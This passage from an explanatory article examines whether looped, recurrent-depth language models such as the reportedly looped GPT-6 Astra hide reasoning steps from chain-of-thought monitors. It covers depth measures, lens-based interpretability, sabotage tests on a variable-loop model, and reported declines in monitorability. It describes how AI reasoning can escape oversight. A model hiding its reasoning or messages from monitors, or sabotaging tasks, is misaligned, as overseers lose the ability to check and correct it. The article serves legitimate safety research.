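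Sheffield and colleagues set a stricter standard that developers can apply before training. A point in the model's computation counts as readable only if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code, and later design changes have not added other kinds of output or given the tokens a different use. A looped state fails this standard because the next loop receives the whole vector, including everything the lens left out. In an ordinary transformer, only the token it writes passes from the top of the stack back to the bottom.

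The stricter standard still counts written reasoning as readable even if later training makes it garbled or misleading, so a low depth does not guarantee that the text is informative.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These distinctions became the subject of public argument on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development, that Astra used "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Hashim (2026), *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and co-author of the depth measure by Sheffield and colleagues, said the news, if accurate, might be the worst development yet for AI safety and security.

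OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring written reasoning. He said that the depth of the computation graph in its frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not say whether Astra loops its layers, and when Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to his statement.

Everything else is inference. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's more recent models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. Nobody outside OpenAI can check, because the company has not published GPT-4's layer count either.

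If Pachocki's figure is right, it rules out the most alarming reading of the report, in which Astra carries out thousands of hidden steps for every word. The figure doesn't show how many loops the model could run if OpenAI changed the setting. Hashim also describes an objection that applies whatever the model's depth. Some researchers think a company should never give up any monitorability for performance, because others will follow.

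### Is a loop worse than a deeper stack?

One argument against worrying about recurrence is that a monitor faces the same number of hidden steps when a developer replaces 120 layers with 60 layers run twice. The repeated weights may even restrict what the model can compute.

Running every layer twice doubles a model's depth immediately, which is still a large increase by the standards of ordinary scaling. Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active per token. They estimate that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will rise by about 22% a year and take three to four years to double.

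Depth is also easier to add to a looped model, which can sometimes run extra passes with the weights it has, whereas an ordinary model needs new layers to be trained. Developers have a commercial reason to use loops, too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* that a version of Inkling 2 Mini without loops cost 7.5% less to train but needed 140% more compute in use to match the looped one.

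It is uncertain whether developers will use many more loops, because extra loops do not always help. Ouro got worse beyond the four loops it was trained with. Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers settled on two because more loops brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. Huginn gained little on maths problems after the first few loops. There is still a risk that someone will increase the loop count, but it depends on training methods that make the extra loops useful.

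Looping arguably also helps interpretation. A model that can stop after any of several loops has to end each loop in a state that its output layers can read, and the lens tests on Ouro confirmed this. An ordinary model of equal depth has no such stopping points. But Ouro-2.6B gives only four good readings in 192 virtual layers, one every 48 layers.

Lens readings also give much less information than written reasoning. A sentence can give a plan and the reason for it, while a lens returns a ranked list of tokens at one position. "Italy" in Ouro's second loop shows that the model has identified a country, but not what it will do with the information. A monitoring system could record the top token after every loop and flag any changes. In most of the looped models that Olszowiec and colleagues tested, this would flag a minority of tokens, because the top token after one loop was usually the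 final one. Many of the flagged changes might affect only wording.

Sheffield and colleagues doubt that interpretability tools can soon replace written reasoning. They predict that deeply recurrent models will be especially hard to interpret, because such models may follow several lines of thought at once or rely on concepts that people lack. The best-known example of parallel lines of thought, Coconut's supposed search, largely failed to hold up in control experiments, but Coconut is tiny compared with the models Sheffield and colleagues have in mind.

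### One model with different numbers of loops

Comparing two companies' models cannot isolate the effect of looping, because the models also differ in data, size and training. Thinking Machines Lab avoided this problem by training a research version of Inkling 2 Mini that can run different numbers of loops with the same weights. The lab released this variable-loop model alongside the main one in November 2026.

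One test measured the model's no-chain-of-thought time horizon, which is the time a person would need for the hardest tasks the model can do without writing any reasoning. The horizon rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. If the research model has the same layout as Inkling 2 Mini, three passes give it 48 virtual layers instead of 24, so doubling the depth multiplied the horizon by about 2.3. On a separate benchmark of serial reasoning, scores kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as the model had trained with. This is direct evidence that a user can sometimes add hidden steps after training.

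The gain seems to come from extra reasoning steps rather than better recall. More passes improved results on long texts but not on tests of factual knowledge, which is consistent with looping adding no weights for storing facts.

When the model did write out its reasoning, the text became shorter with more loops but stayed legible. However, a monitor can understand every sentence and still miss a step that the model no longer writes down. Looped models also don't necessarily write less than others. Artificial Analysis found that Inkling 2 Mini used about 38% more output tokens than Qwen3.8 27B to reach the same overall score.

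Thinking Machines Lab also tested for sabotage, in which a model acting as an agent can undermine its task. The results did not trend upward as loops were added. This is evidence against the idea that a few more loops by themselves make a model more prone to sabotage. It is weaker evidence about larger models, because a model with a 37-second horizon can do little planning without writing.

### What has changed in frontier models

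The strongest models have much more of that capacity. AISI tested how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing any working. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems of about 6 minutes. (The times describe the difficulty of the problems, not how long the models took.)

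Written reasoning has also become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. The system card calls the drop in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text, and reports that the model's alignment has improved.

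Nobody has shown that looping is the cause. Sheffield and colleagues say that the cause is unclear and that greater depth could be a significant factor. Pachocki has said that monitorability is declining for reasons that do not depend on architecture, and AISI's wider results give this some support. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Their tests also covered models from other developers.

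The size of the change also suggests that depth is not the only cause. Astra's unwritten maths improved more than sixfold on the previous best, while doubling the depth of the variable-loop model improved its horizon 2.3 times, though on different tasks and at a far smaller scale. A proper test would run Astra with fewer loops, if it uses loops, and measure how much its written reasoning then reveals. Only OpenAI can do that, but any researcher can run the same experiment on the variable-loop model and compare what probes and lenses recover at each number of loops with what the model writes.
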